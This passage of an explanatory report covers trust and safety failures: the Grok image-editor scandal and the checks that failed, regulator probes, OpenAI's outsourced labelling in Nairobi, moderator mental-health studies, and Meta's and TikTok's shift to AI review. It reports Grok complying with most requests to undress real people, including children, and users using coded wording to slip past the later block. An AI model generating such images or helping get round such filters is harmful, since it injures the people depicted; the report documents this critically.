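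X had its own safety staff who understood abuse on the platform, but cuts after Musk's purchase had reduced their number. In November The Information reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. Gold's sources said the remaining staff had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. xAI owned X, but two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams struggled even to find out which xAI team to contact.

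### The argument over limits

Two of the Post's sources said X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. A separate source told Gold that staff had also raised concerns about Grok's content with Musk.

The most direct evidence of Musk's own view comes from a single source, who told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. The source said that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. xAI sent CNN only an automated email, and neither Musk nor the company answered the Post's detailed questions.

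Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company would immediately fix any bug that "adversarial hacking" of prompts exposed. His denial covered only naked images, but most of the complaints were about children in bikinis or underwear. Hacking also doesn't explain the first weeks, when users could get bikini images just by asking. The explanation fits better after January 14, when some users turned to coded wording to get past the new block.

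### The checks that failed

A trust and safety team has several chances to stop this kind of abuse before it reaches the public. Most of what outsiders know about those chances at xAI comes from Gold and from Siddiqui and colleagues.

| Check | What it normally does | What happened with Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbids the images in writing | xAI's policy already banned pornographic likenesses of people and any sexualisation of children |
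| Abuse testing | Staff try to produce banned images before launch | The coverage mentions no such test; X's safety teams had warned of the misuse |
| Limit on editing real people | Refuses to undress a person in a photograph | Missing or ineffective at launch; X announced one on January 14 |
| Image filter | Scans pictures for children or nudity before they appear | Failed to stop many images, if one was running |
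| Hash matching | Recognises abuse images already in a database | Could not recognise newly made images |
| Gradual release | Opens the tool to a few users first | X gave the editor to anyone with an account |

The policy was adequate as written, though a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as pornographic. xAI hardly needed testing to find the problem. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them. That June, a post on X about such edits got more than 27 million views.

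Gold's source questioned whether xAI still used tools from two outside suppliers, Thorn and Hive, to check for child abuse material, or relied on Grok instead. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can build a filter that detects children in images and makes the model more cautious. Such a filter slows the response, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. These drawbacks would all matter to a company trying to make its product faster and less restrictive.

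Human reviewers could not have made up for the missing limits. At the peak, Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day. At ten seconds per image, xAI would have needed about 170 people working eight-hour shifts to look at them all, and by then the images would already have been public.

xAI had also changed what it taught the model. It originally told workers on several teams to skip sexual material when labelling Grok's outputs, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, two people told the Post, and one was told it was fine to label AI-made nude images. The change removed a protection that had worked through training, months before the senior safety staff left.

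### What regulators did

Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it four days to explain itself. On January 12 it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risks to British users, including before making any significant change to its service. This duty seems to cover the launch, because adding a public image editor is a significant change.

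The Act covers images that users share, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom said in February that it therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, opened its own investigation into how X and xAI had developed Grok and what safeguards they had used. On February 6 it also became a crime in Britain to create or request such images.

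By mid-October Ofcom had issued no provisional finding. It had discovered that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator then set aside its investigation of the duties that specifically protect children, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. The case still covers child abuse material and X's risk assessment. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

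The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on January 26, and it was still pending in early December. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X had produced under the Act and found that none assessed Grok. One described the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" with controls in order. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X should have assessed Grok too. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave new AI features out of their risk assessments. A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December.

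India ordered X to carry out a technical, procedural and "governance-level" review of Grok, and Malaysia and France opened investigations. In the United States, California's attorney general also opened an investigation, but Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described limited government intervention while the tool kept running. PBS reported that Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued for negligence over images of her.

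None of these actions set a minimum number of safety staff or required xAI to fill the three posts. Ofcom's codes of practice contain the nearest thing to a staffing rule, listing "adequately resourcing and training content moderation teams" among the measures a platform can take. The codes would have applied most naturally to X's reviewers, who had no control over Grok. India's order came closest to addressing who was in charge. To prevent a repeat, a regulator could require a named person to sign the risk assessment before a launch, so that a vacancy in product safety would delay the launch.

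### Too few staff, or a product choice?

Understaffing explains some of what happened. X's staff couldn't find the right people at xAI, which had very few of them. Images also seem to have kept getting through after January 14 because a small team was working in a hurry, since blocking the word "bikini" is much easier than recognising every way of asking for the same thing. After the scandal, xAI advertised for safety engineers and a manager to deal with law enforcement, which suggests it thought it had too few people doing this work.

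The December departures, however, came too late to be the main cause. Grok was already producing undressed images of people in the spring, and xAI relaxed its labelling rules by the summer. X's safety staff had spotted the danger and told their managers, so a larger team giving the same warning might have made little difference unless someone on it could delay the launch.

xAI chose the size of the team, and it could move quickly when it wanted something. An engineer on Grok Imagine said the company had asked his team to build a competitive video generator from scratch in about three months, and that Musk personally reviewed the work (Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk’s xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026)). Musk was also pressing staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok, two people told the Post. xAI released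 a flirtatious companion called Ani, with instructions to be jealous and sexual. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72 per cent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed the guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The order of the restrictions supports this. X began charging for the editor six days before it blocked the images, although it could have switched the editor off on January 1 without hiring anyone.

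Part of that choice can be defended, since adults can reasonably want sexual images of invented people or of themselves, and rival chatbots refuse many harmless requests. Musk said that Grok's permissive settings should allow nudity only of "imaginary adult humans". But that rule and xAI's own usage policy would both have excluded nearly everything that caused the scandal. The evidence therefore suggests that xAI deliberately loosened the product and released it without working limits, though it doesn't show that anyone there wanted images of children.

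Much of the case against Musk personally still depends on accounts from anonymous former employees. The launch records would be better evidence, since they should show who approved the editor, whether anyone had tested it and what happened to the warnings. Ofcom has sent X legally binding requests for information and said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

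## Outsourced reviewers in Nairobi

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech to Nairobi, where workers for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, labelled them so that a classifier could learn to recognise similar text. By contrast, when xAI let workers label AI-made nude images in 2025, the labels could help Grok learn to make more of them. OpenAI's contract with Sama was small and ended early, but it is one of the few of its kind whose price, pay and quotas are public.

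### What OpenAI paid for

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, learned to write from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that much text by hand. OpenAI instead built a classifier to detect abuse. Sama's workers read tens of thousands of passages and labeled the kind of abuse in each, and the classifier learned from these examples to spot the same kinds of abuse in new text. OpenAI built the classifier into ChatGPT to catch toxic replies before users saw them, and the work also helped OpenAI remove toxic text from training data.

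About three dozen Sama employees read the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Richard Mathenge, whom TIME profiled, spent months on the work. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some were graphic accounts of child abuse, torture or suicide. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one said he had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

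The work also required judgement. One labeller was reviewing a story in which Batman's sidekick, Robin, is raped and later begins to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but the project documents don't contain a reply.

The workers, Sama and OpenAI gave Perrigo different accounts of the conditions.

| | Workers and internal documents | Sama | OpenAI |
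|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no targets |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Left pay to Sama |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only have group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time | Understood that one-to-one sessions were available |
| Why the work ended | Bad press about Sama's work for Facebook | OpenAI's request for illegal images | Called the image request a miscommunication |

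At 250 passages a shift, a worker has just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight at 70. A 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a worker on the higher quota would have to skim the long ones. Both quota figures could be accurate if 70 was the official target and supervisors pushed for more, but Perrigo's article doesn't establish whether that was the case.

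OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. Most workers were junior labellers, who took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, presumably before tax. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, less than the annual salary Anthropic now offers a child-safety analyst.

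### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began, and that it stopped the pilot as soon as its Nairobi staff objected. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

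Managers told four Sama employees that the OpenAI work was ending for another reason, the investigation TIME had published on February 14 into Sama's work for Facebook. Moderators on that work watched killings and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after the investigation appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." The timing supports this account, but the image pilot went wrong in the same weeks, and both could have contributed.

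Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months early. Some workers lost their jobs. Most moved to other projects, keeping their basic salary of $170 a month but losing a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, which had made up nearly 30 per cent of their regular pay. One worker recalled that when managers said Sama no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the staff replied that the work supported their families. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation, including a $3.9 million Facebook contract, which eliminated about 200 more jobs in Nairobi.

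### Where the turnover goes

A company that outsources review can look much smaller than the workforce it depends on. Twitter, for example, directly employed only about one in 25 of its reviewers before Elon Musk bought it. When an outsourced reviewer resigned, a vendor had to find and train a replacement, and Twitter's own turnover rate stayed the same.

For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed reviewers at one international moderation firm, who had been in the job for an average of 21 months. If a vendor's reviewers stay for 20 months on average, a team of 100 loses five people a month, or 60 a year. If a newcomer takes three months to become reliable, about 15 of the 100 are still learning at any time. This turnover affects the client indirectly, through the contract price and mistakes.

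A cancelled contract can remove a whole team's experience at once. OpenAI kept Sama's labels, but the three dozen people who had learned to apply OpenAI's categories moved to other work or lost their jobs. Turnover may also be highest in the queues that require the most difficult judgements. A reviewer interviewed for *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) had seen more people leave the queues for child abuse and terrorism than the queues for bullying or election misinformation.

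Outsourcing lets a client add speakers of a new language or handle a sudden rise in reports without hiring permanent staff. It also brings jobs to places that need them, as the Sama workers' protest shows. But the client loses sight of working conditions. OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that Sama's workers could refuse any task without penalty and had limits on their exposure to explicit material. Those protections are sensible, but OpenAI was relying on Sama to provide them.

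### Working for a vendor in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former reviewers for Meta and TikTok from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them (*Beyond Content Exposure*, 2026). Some had applied for jobs advertised as "customer service" or translation and learned what the work was only when training began. By then many had moved to another country and couldn't afford to move back.

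Vendors brought reviewers in on short work permits and often failed to replace those permits with longer ones. Badru (a pseudonym), who reviews for TikTok, said his heart sinks when he sees a police officer, because officers ask for money if he can't produce valid papers. Reviewers with expired permits also can't take the annual trip home that their employers are supposed to fund. Some colleagues got two days' notice that the vendor would not renew their contracts.

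The vendors also monitor how much of the day each person spends working in the system. Bogale described finishing his 20 videos for the hour and then refreshing an empty queue to keep up his score. Nedum's employer blocked YouTube on work computers, so he couldn't watch football highlights during a break. Zeyneb said that when a client visited her office, the project manager followed him even to the toilet so that no reviewer could speak to him alone.

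None of this is direct evidence about the vendors that AI developers use now. OpenAI did not disclose its outsourcing partners at the time of Perrigo's investigation, and none of the surveys reports separately on people who review chatbot conversations. These reviewers probably read more text and watch less video, and they may have to judge whether a particular user is about to hurt someone, as OpenAI's reviewers did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

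AI developers also need red-teamers, who test a model by trying to make it produce something harmful. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares them with content moderators because both document one harm after another and often work under confidentiality agreements. Red-teamers also have to play the malicious user, so they have to think up abuse as well as read it.

### What the work does to people

Shulruff and Menking distinguish several conditions that this work can cause. Secondary traumatic stress comes from empathy with people who have been through trauma, and it produces symptoms like those of direct victims, such as intrusive images and constant watchfulness. Burnout combines exhaustion, detachment and a sense of achieving little, and it can come from bad management alone. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a clinical diagnosis for longer-lasting effects of trauma. Under American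 psychiatry's diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to trauma through images at work can qualify as a cause. A reviewer who pictures an abused child whenever a niece visits probably has secondary traumatic stress. One who stops caring after a year of missed quotas is more likely to be burned out, and a lower quota might help that person more than trauma therapy would.

Reviewers also have to classify what they see without being able to intervene, as *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) points out, whereas a social worker can visit a child at risk.

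In 2022, Spence and colleagues interviewed 11 people who reviewed child sexual abuse material. The reviewers described images that returned during sex with their partners, and some avoided children, especially children who might become upset. Coworkers often left when they had children or planned to. Several interviewees had learned to shut off their feelings within a few months, and some said the work no longer affected them, though each could give an example of when it had. The researchers did not test for any diagnosis, so the interviews can't show how common the harm is.

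The surveys measured rates using different methods and very different samples. Two used CORE-10, ten questions about distress in the past week, on which a score of 10 or below is healthy and 25 or above is severe. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used separate questionnaires for PTSD and depression, and included interviews with its American participants.

| Study | Reviewers | Main results |
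|---|---|---|
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 at one firm, mostly in Asia | Average CORE-10 score 10.7; 24% had moderate to severe distress |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | 26% probable PTSD and 48% probable depression, by questionnaire |
| Gauthier and colleagues, United States | 19 in the Seattle area | 26% probable PTSD by questionnaire, but one person in 19 by clinical interview |
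| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 from Africa, 62% of them former reviewers | Average CORE-10 score 21.9; 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress |

The American interviews are a good reason to distrust headlines about PTSD, because a questionnaire can pick up general distress as well as trauma. Five of the 19 reviewers scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed only one with PTSD. The questionnaire also flagged 15 per cent of a comparison group of technical-support staff and ordinary data labellers, none of whom had PTSD according to the interviewers.

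The evidence on depression is stronger. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three of the 19 reviewers and in none of the 26 people in the comparison group. Eleven reviewers had suffered major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven in the other group. But nobody had assessed the reviewers before they took the job, so some of the depression may have started before then.

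The African average is twice that of Spence and DeMarco's firm, and working conditions are only one possible reason. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through reviewers' online groups, where people with grievances may be more likely to answer, while about 80 per cent of the other firm's reviewers took part. The African reviewers also saw disturbing material far more often. Two-thirds saw it several times a day, while only 29 per cent of the other firm's reviewers saw it at least daily. Current TikTok reviewers in Africa averaged 17.2, well above the other firm's 10.7, so former staff don't account for the whole gap.

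Former TikTok reviewers scored higher still, at 21.1. The damage may last or even grow after people leave, as several interviewees believed, or the most distressed people may leave first. Money matters too, because former reviewers who had found other work scored about four points lower than those without a job.

The researchers found no clear difference in distress between Meta's and TikTok's reviewers after allowing for whether they had left the job and for other differences. The paper's unadjusted comparison is misleading. It reports at least moderate-to-severe distress in 78 per cent of Meta reviewers, all of whom had left, and 47 per cent of TikTok reviewers. But 47 per cent is the rate for former TikTok reviewers only. The paper's own counts for current and former TikTok reviewers add up to 30 out of 78, or 38 per cent.

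Abdelkadir and colleagues also cite a medical report from Kenya, which the press covered in December 2024, in which doctors diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators. Doctors' diagnoses are stronger evidence than questionnaire scores, but these moderators were not a random sample of the workforce, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among reviewers in general.

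### Which protections help

There is reasonable support for limiting how often reviewers see the worst material. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, reviewers who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The African survey found a similar pattern. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of hours per day, but most of their participants spent four hours or less on such material, perhaps because employers already capped it. The studies support having a limit but don't show where to set it. None tested a limit by giving one to some reviewers and not to others.

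The evidence that a slower pace would help is more indirect. Reviewers in both sets of interviews complained about quotas, and Gauthier and colleagues found more depression where staff thought their employer cared little about wellness. A lower quota could also have an unwelcome effect if reviewers spend longer on each image, so it would have to come with proper breaks or other tasks.

Blurring images or turning them grey is cheap and popular with companies. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 mostly disturbing pictures in colour, in grey or blurred. The three groups felt equally bad afterwards and had about as many unwanted memories of the pictures. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70 per cent chose unaltered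 images. Those who chose blur or grey did no better. People who saw blurred pictures reported working hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help.

Few of the participants had ever been moderators, and they did the task only once, so moderators might still benefit over months of work. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan that used real moderators. Two weeks of grey images increased their positive feelings, blurring reduced them, and neither changed their negative feelings. Zeyneb objected that with the grey overlay in her own software she might miss a violation and lose marks for accuracy, so a company that penalises every error gives moderators a reason not to use such a tool.

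Counselling has a mixed record. At Spence and DeMarco's firm, 61 per cent of reviewers said the wellbeing service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent thought it improved their mental health. People who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no clear difference in general distress. All 15 African interviewees found their programmes unhelpful. Tanisha calculated that the two therapists on a shift could see at most 42 of more than 200 staff. Others said counsellors passed what they heard on to managers.

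That last complaint may explain much of the difference between the two groups. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, staff who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, although distress may also make people more suspicious. African reviewers asked for therapists from outside the company, which would remove the most obvious reason to stay silent. Reviewers would also need to be able to reach the therapists after leaving the job. Pauline, who had gone home to South Africa, got only a Kenyan phone number that she couldn't afford to call.

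Support from colleagues and friends looks more promising. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, international reviewers had fewer symptoms of depression if they felt connected to others or had told more people about their job. An earlier interview study, which Shulruff and Menking summarise, also found that talking to others helped, though friends and family often didn't understand. Confidentiality agreements make such conversations harder. A company could narrow these agreements at almost no cost, so that reviewers still couldn't name users or clients but could tell a spouse what kind of day they'd had.

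Reviewers also want software to warn them what is in a queue and to remove the worst material before anyone sees it. This would reduce exposure but also leave fewer jobs.

### Unions and lawsuits

*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how moderators who review for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT have organised in Nairobi. One of them, a former university science teacher, saw friends' faces in the material within weeks of starting at Sama. More than 150 moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union. CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits Perrigo's Facebook investigation with prompting both the vote to unionise and a lawsuit against the company.

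High turnover makes a union harder to build, because members keep leaving and a vendor can decline to renew an organiser's contract. Nathan, who had reviewed content for Meta, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that moderation firms would not hire him because he had sued his former employer. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (COTU is Kenya's national trade union federation) that a Kenyan court has since ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling strengthens reviewers' legal position, but it doesn't require clients to keep their contracts in Nairobi.

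The lawsuits have continued. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. One of them, identified in the case only as MAE, accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not comply. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative.

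The cases raise the question of who is responsible when one company sets the rules and another employs the people who apply them. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama managed pay and mental health care. Courts elsewhere have already treated reviewers' illnesses as a matter for employers. Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness came from work, and a settlement Meta reached with moderators who said it had failed to protect them. The Nairobi dispute over Meta's responsibility was still going on in mid-November 2026, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

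Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that this has effectively put it on Meta's side. Her article is about a separate case, in which the petitioners say that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. But the government has the same incentive when reviewers bring claims, since a vendor that faces higher costs in Nairobi can move the work to Ghana or Tunisia, where moderation firms already operate.

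## Replacing reviewers with AI at TikTok and Meta

Companies can make content review cheaper by moving the work to another country or giving it to software, and TikTok and Meta did some of both in 2025 and 2026. TikTok mostly cut its own employees, while Meta began with its vendors, so many of the reviewers who lost their jobs had never been Meta employees.

### The cuts

| Announced | Company and place | Jobs | Reason given |
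|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TikTok, Dublin | About 300 at risk | None; TikTok declined to comment |
| 2025 | Telus, for Meta, Barcelona | 2,062 | End of Meta's contract |
| July 2025 | TikTok, Berlin | 165, including 150 in trust and safety | Efficiency |
| Summer 2025 | TikTok, Netherlands | 300 | Not reported |
| August 2025 | TikTok, London | About 300, by the union's count | Speed and effectiveness |
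| Late 2025 | Covalen, for Meta, Dublin | 300 | Not reported |
| 2026 | Covalen, for Meta, Dublin | About 700 at risk | Meta's reduced use of vendors |
| July 2026 | TikTok, Dublin | 667 at risk, about 320 new posts | Reorganisation |
| August 2026 | TikTok, Nashville | 250, including moderation staff | Not reported |

The clearest case of replacement is Berlin, where TikTok employees' tasks would go either to AI or to outside firms, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks large layoffs. In London, TikTok planned to use large language models and to centralise the work in hubs such as Dublin and Lisbon, according to People Matters' *After India return, TikTok axes hundreds of UK moderator roles* (2025). Less than a year later, it was cutting jobs in Dublin as well. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports that the company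 spoke of keeping its teams "scalable and agile" and did not attribute the July 2026 round to AI. About 20 people in Singapore also lost their jobs in that round, according to AsiaOne's *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, dates the Nashville closure to October 5.

The Barcelona layoffs have the weakest connection to AI. Telus, a Canadian firm, had reviewed posts for Meta there since 2018, and the companies' lawyers told a court that Telus cut the jobs because Meta had ended the contract (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). Meta had loosened its rules that January, so it may have needed less review. At Covalen, an Irish vendor, Eurofound (2026) links the 700 job cuts to Meta's decision to rely less on outside firms. Covalen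 also sold Meta AI training services, so some of its staff may have helped train the AI that replaced them.

The figures for TikTok's job cuts in Dublin are unreliable. In March 2025, TikTok notified the Irish government of cuts covering about a tenth of a workforce of almost 3,000, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025). In September, Eurofound (2025) put the number of jobs that would be lost at about 30, while Irish unions accused TikTok of dismissing people in "quiet" batches. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, describes the 667 posts at risk in 2026 as 40 per cent of TikTok's Irish staff. That would mean a workforce of under 1,700, so either it had nearly halved in sixteen months or the percentage is wrong. Subtracting the new posts reported in The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements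 to staff in Dublin* (2026) leaves a net loss of nearly 350, which TikTok rounds down to about 300.

Unions in London and Barcelona say the companies were also getting rid of troublesome workers. TikTok announced the London cuts just before staff were due to vote on union recognition, and the Communication Workers Union called this "union-busting" in *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies “Union Busting” And “Putting Millions At Risk”* (2025). TikTok also cut teams in Germany and the Netherlands the same summer, so the vote can't fully explain the London cuts, though it may have affected their timing. In Barcelona, a minority union called FIST sued Telus and Meta to have the layoffs annulled. FIST says more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in. The court heard the case in September 2026 and gave no date for a ruling.

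Regulators have paid more attention to the content users see than to the dismissals. Israel reports that in July 2026, the month of the Dublin announcement, the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect minors from bullying and possible predators. The case could end in a large fine, but that wouldn't require TikTok to keep any particular team. Ireland's union for the sector wants closer oversight of TikTok, according to the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*.

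### What Meta handed over

Meta automated part of its risk assessment before it made its largest change to review. Documents obtained by the broadcaster NPR in May 2025 described a plan to automate 90 per cent of the checks Meta makes before it changes a product. According to The Decoder, under the plan the product team fills in a questionnaire and an AI system assesses the risks from the answers. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before a team could release it.

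Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, keep people for complex ones, and use a separate process for the EU. But according to Fortune (2025), the documents also listed youth risk, violent content and AI safety as subjects to automate. These hardly seem low-risk. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director of responsible innovation, accepted that the old process could be more efficient but warned that if Meta went too far, "the quality of review and the outcomes are going to suffer".

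The questionnaire's obvious weakness is that the people who want to launch the product write the answers. If xAI had used one for Grok's image editor, and the team had described the editor as a tool for improving photographs, an automated assessor might have flagged few risks. An experienced human would probably have asked what happens when somebody uploads a picture of a classmate.

Meta (2026) announced the larger change, to the review of posts, in March 2026. Over the next few years, it would introduce more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on vendors. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors.

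The Financial Times reported that by June, language models were handling half of the review requests that had previously gone to people. Meta planned to reach 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper's sources said Meta was doing this mainly to help pay for its investments in AI, and that it would save billions of dollars. Meta denied that and said the reason was quality. A year earlier, Jackson had suggested that social media companies might come to treat their platforms as sources of cash for AI development.

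The 90 per cent figure refers to tasks, but the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to staff. The two shares can be very different because the remaining tasks take longer.

### How a language model reviews a post

When a company changes a rule, it has to collect new labels and retrain an older type of classifier, but it can give a language model the new policy in ordinary words. It also gives the model the post and perhaps some context, such as the post it replies to. The model returns a label and, if asked, the clause the post breaks and a confidence score.

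A platform might ban selling prescription drugs but allow people to discuss their own treatment. One user writes "got spare blues, message me", using slang for opioid pills. The model labels this a violation with a score of 0.97. Another user, who could be a patient or a buyer, writes "anyone know where I can get my blues today, pharmacy's shut", and the model gives this post 0.60. If the company lets software act alone on scores above 0.95 or below 0.05, it removes the first post automatically and sends the second to a reviewer.

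The thresholds determine how many people the company needs. Lowering the threshold for automatic removal from 0.95 to 0.80 would immediately shrink the human queue, but it would also remove more posts that break no rules. The scores are only useful if they are accurate, so somebody has to check a sample by hand. If reviewers find the model was right about only 85 of every 100 posts it scored around 0.95, the company should raise the threshold or fix the model.

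Meta's models also learn from earlier human decisions, including those that reviewers made on appeals. The company used Google's Gemini before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Changing the model can change the decisions even when the policy stays the same, because two models may decide the same case differently when the policy's wording is vague. The sample checks therefore have to start again with each new model.

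### What the accuracy figures show

In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and caught 10 per cent more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta reported in its March statement that, in early tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Another system cut views of adverts containing scams and other serious violations by 7 per cent. The company had already said in 2025 that models were outperforming people in "select policy areas", according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2025).

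These improvements are substantial if they hold up in everyday use, though there is no reason to assume that tired reviewers with a two-minute quota are a very accurate baseline. Meta ran the tests itself, and its March statement does not include the underlying error rates or identify who decided which answers were correct. The choice of judge matters a lot because experienced staff disagree about hard cases.

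An average can also hide worse accuracy for some users. Suppose reviewers make a million decisions a day and get 10 per cent wrong in every language. The model that replaces them gets 8.5 per cent wrong in the large languages, which account for 950,000 of the decisions, and 12.5 per cent wrong in the small ones, which account for the rest. Total errors fall by 13 per cent, from 100,000 to 87,000, but errors in the small languages rise by 25 per cent.

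Meta staff told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company was moving too fast and had too few ways of measuring performance. Meta rejected these criticisms. The staff were anonymous and gave no numbers, so their account is no easier to check than the company's. A former Meta trainer also said that people remain essential to keeping children safe (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*).

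Meta's published data on harmful posts also don't show how replacing reviewers with AI affected moderation. Bullying posts rose from 6–7 of every 10,000 views on Facebook to 7–8 in early 2025, according to TechRound, but the rise followed changes to Meta's rules and came before most of the switch to language models.

TikTok said that automated systems removed 80 per cent of rule-breaking content in October 2024 (TBIJ, 2024) and 85 per cent at the time of the London cuts. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them through automated detection. The remaining 3 per cent could be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day. These percentages measure how much of the removal work software does, but not how many removals were wrong or how many harmful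 videos nobody caught. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

### How many people the remaining queue needs

A hypothetical platform flags 100,000 posts a day. Eighty per cent are easy and take a reviewer 30 seconds each, while the rest are hard and take three minutes each. The average is one minute per post. Each reviewer spends six hours of each shift reviewing posts. The company then introduces a model that handles the easy 80 per cent.

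| | People review everything | AI settles 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for people each day | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Average time per post | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Reviewing hours each day | 1,667 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers on duty | 278 | 167 |
| Hard cases per reviewer each day | 72 | 120 |

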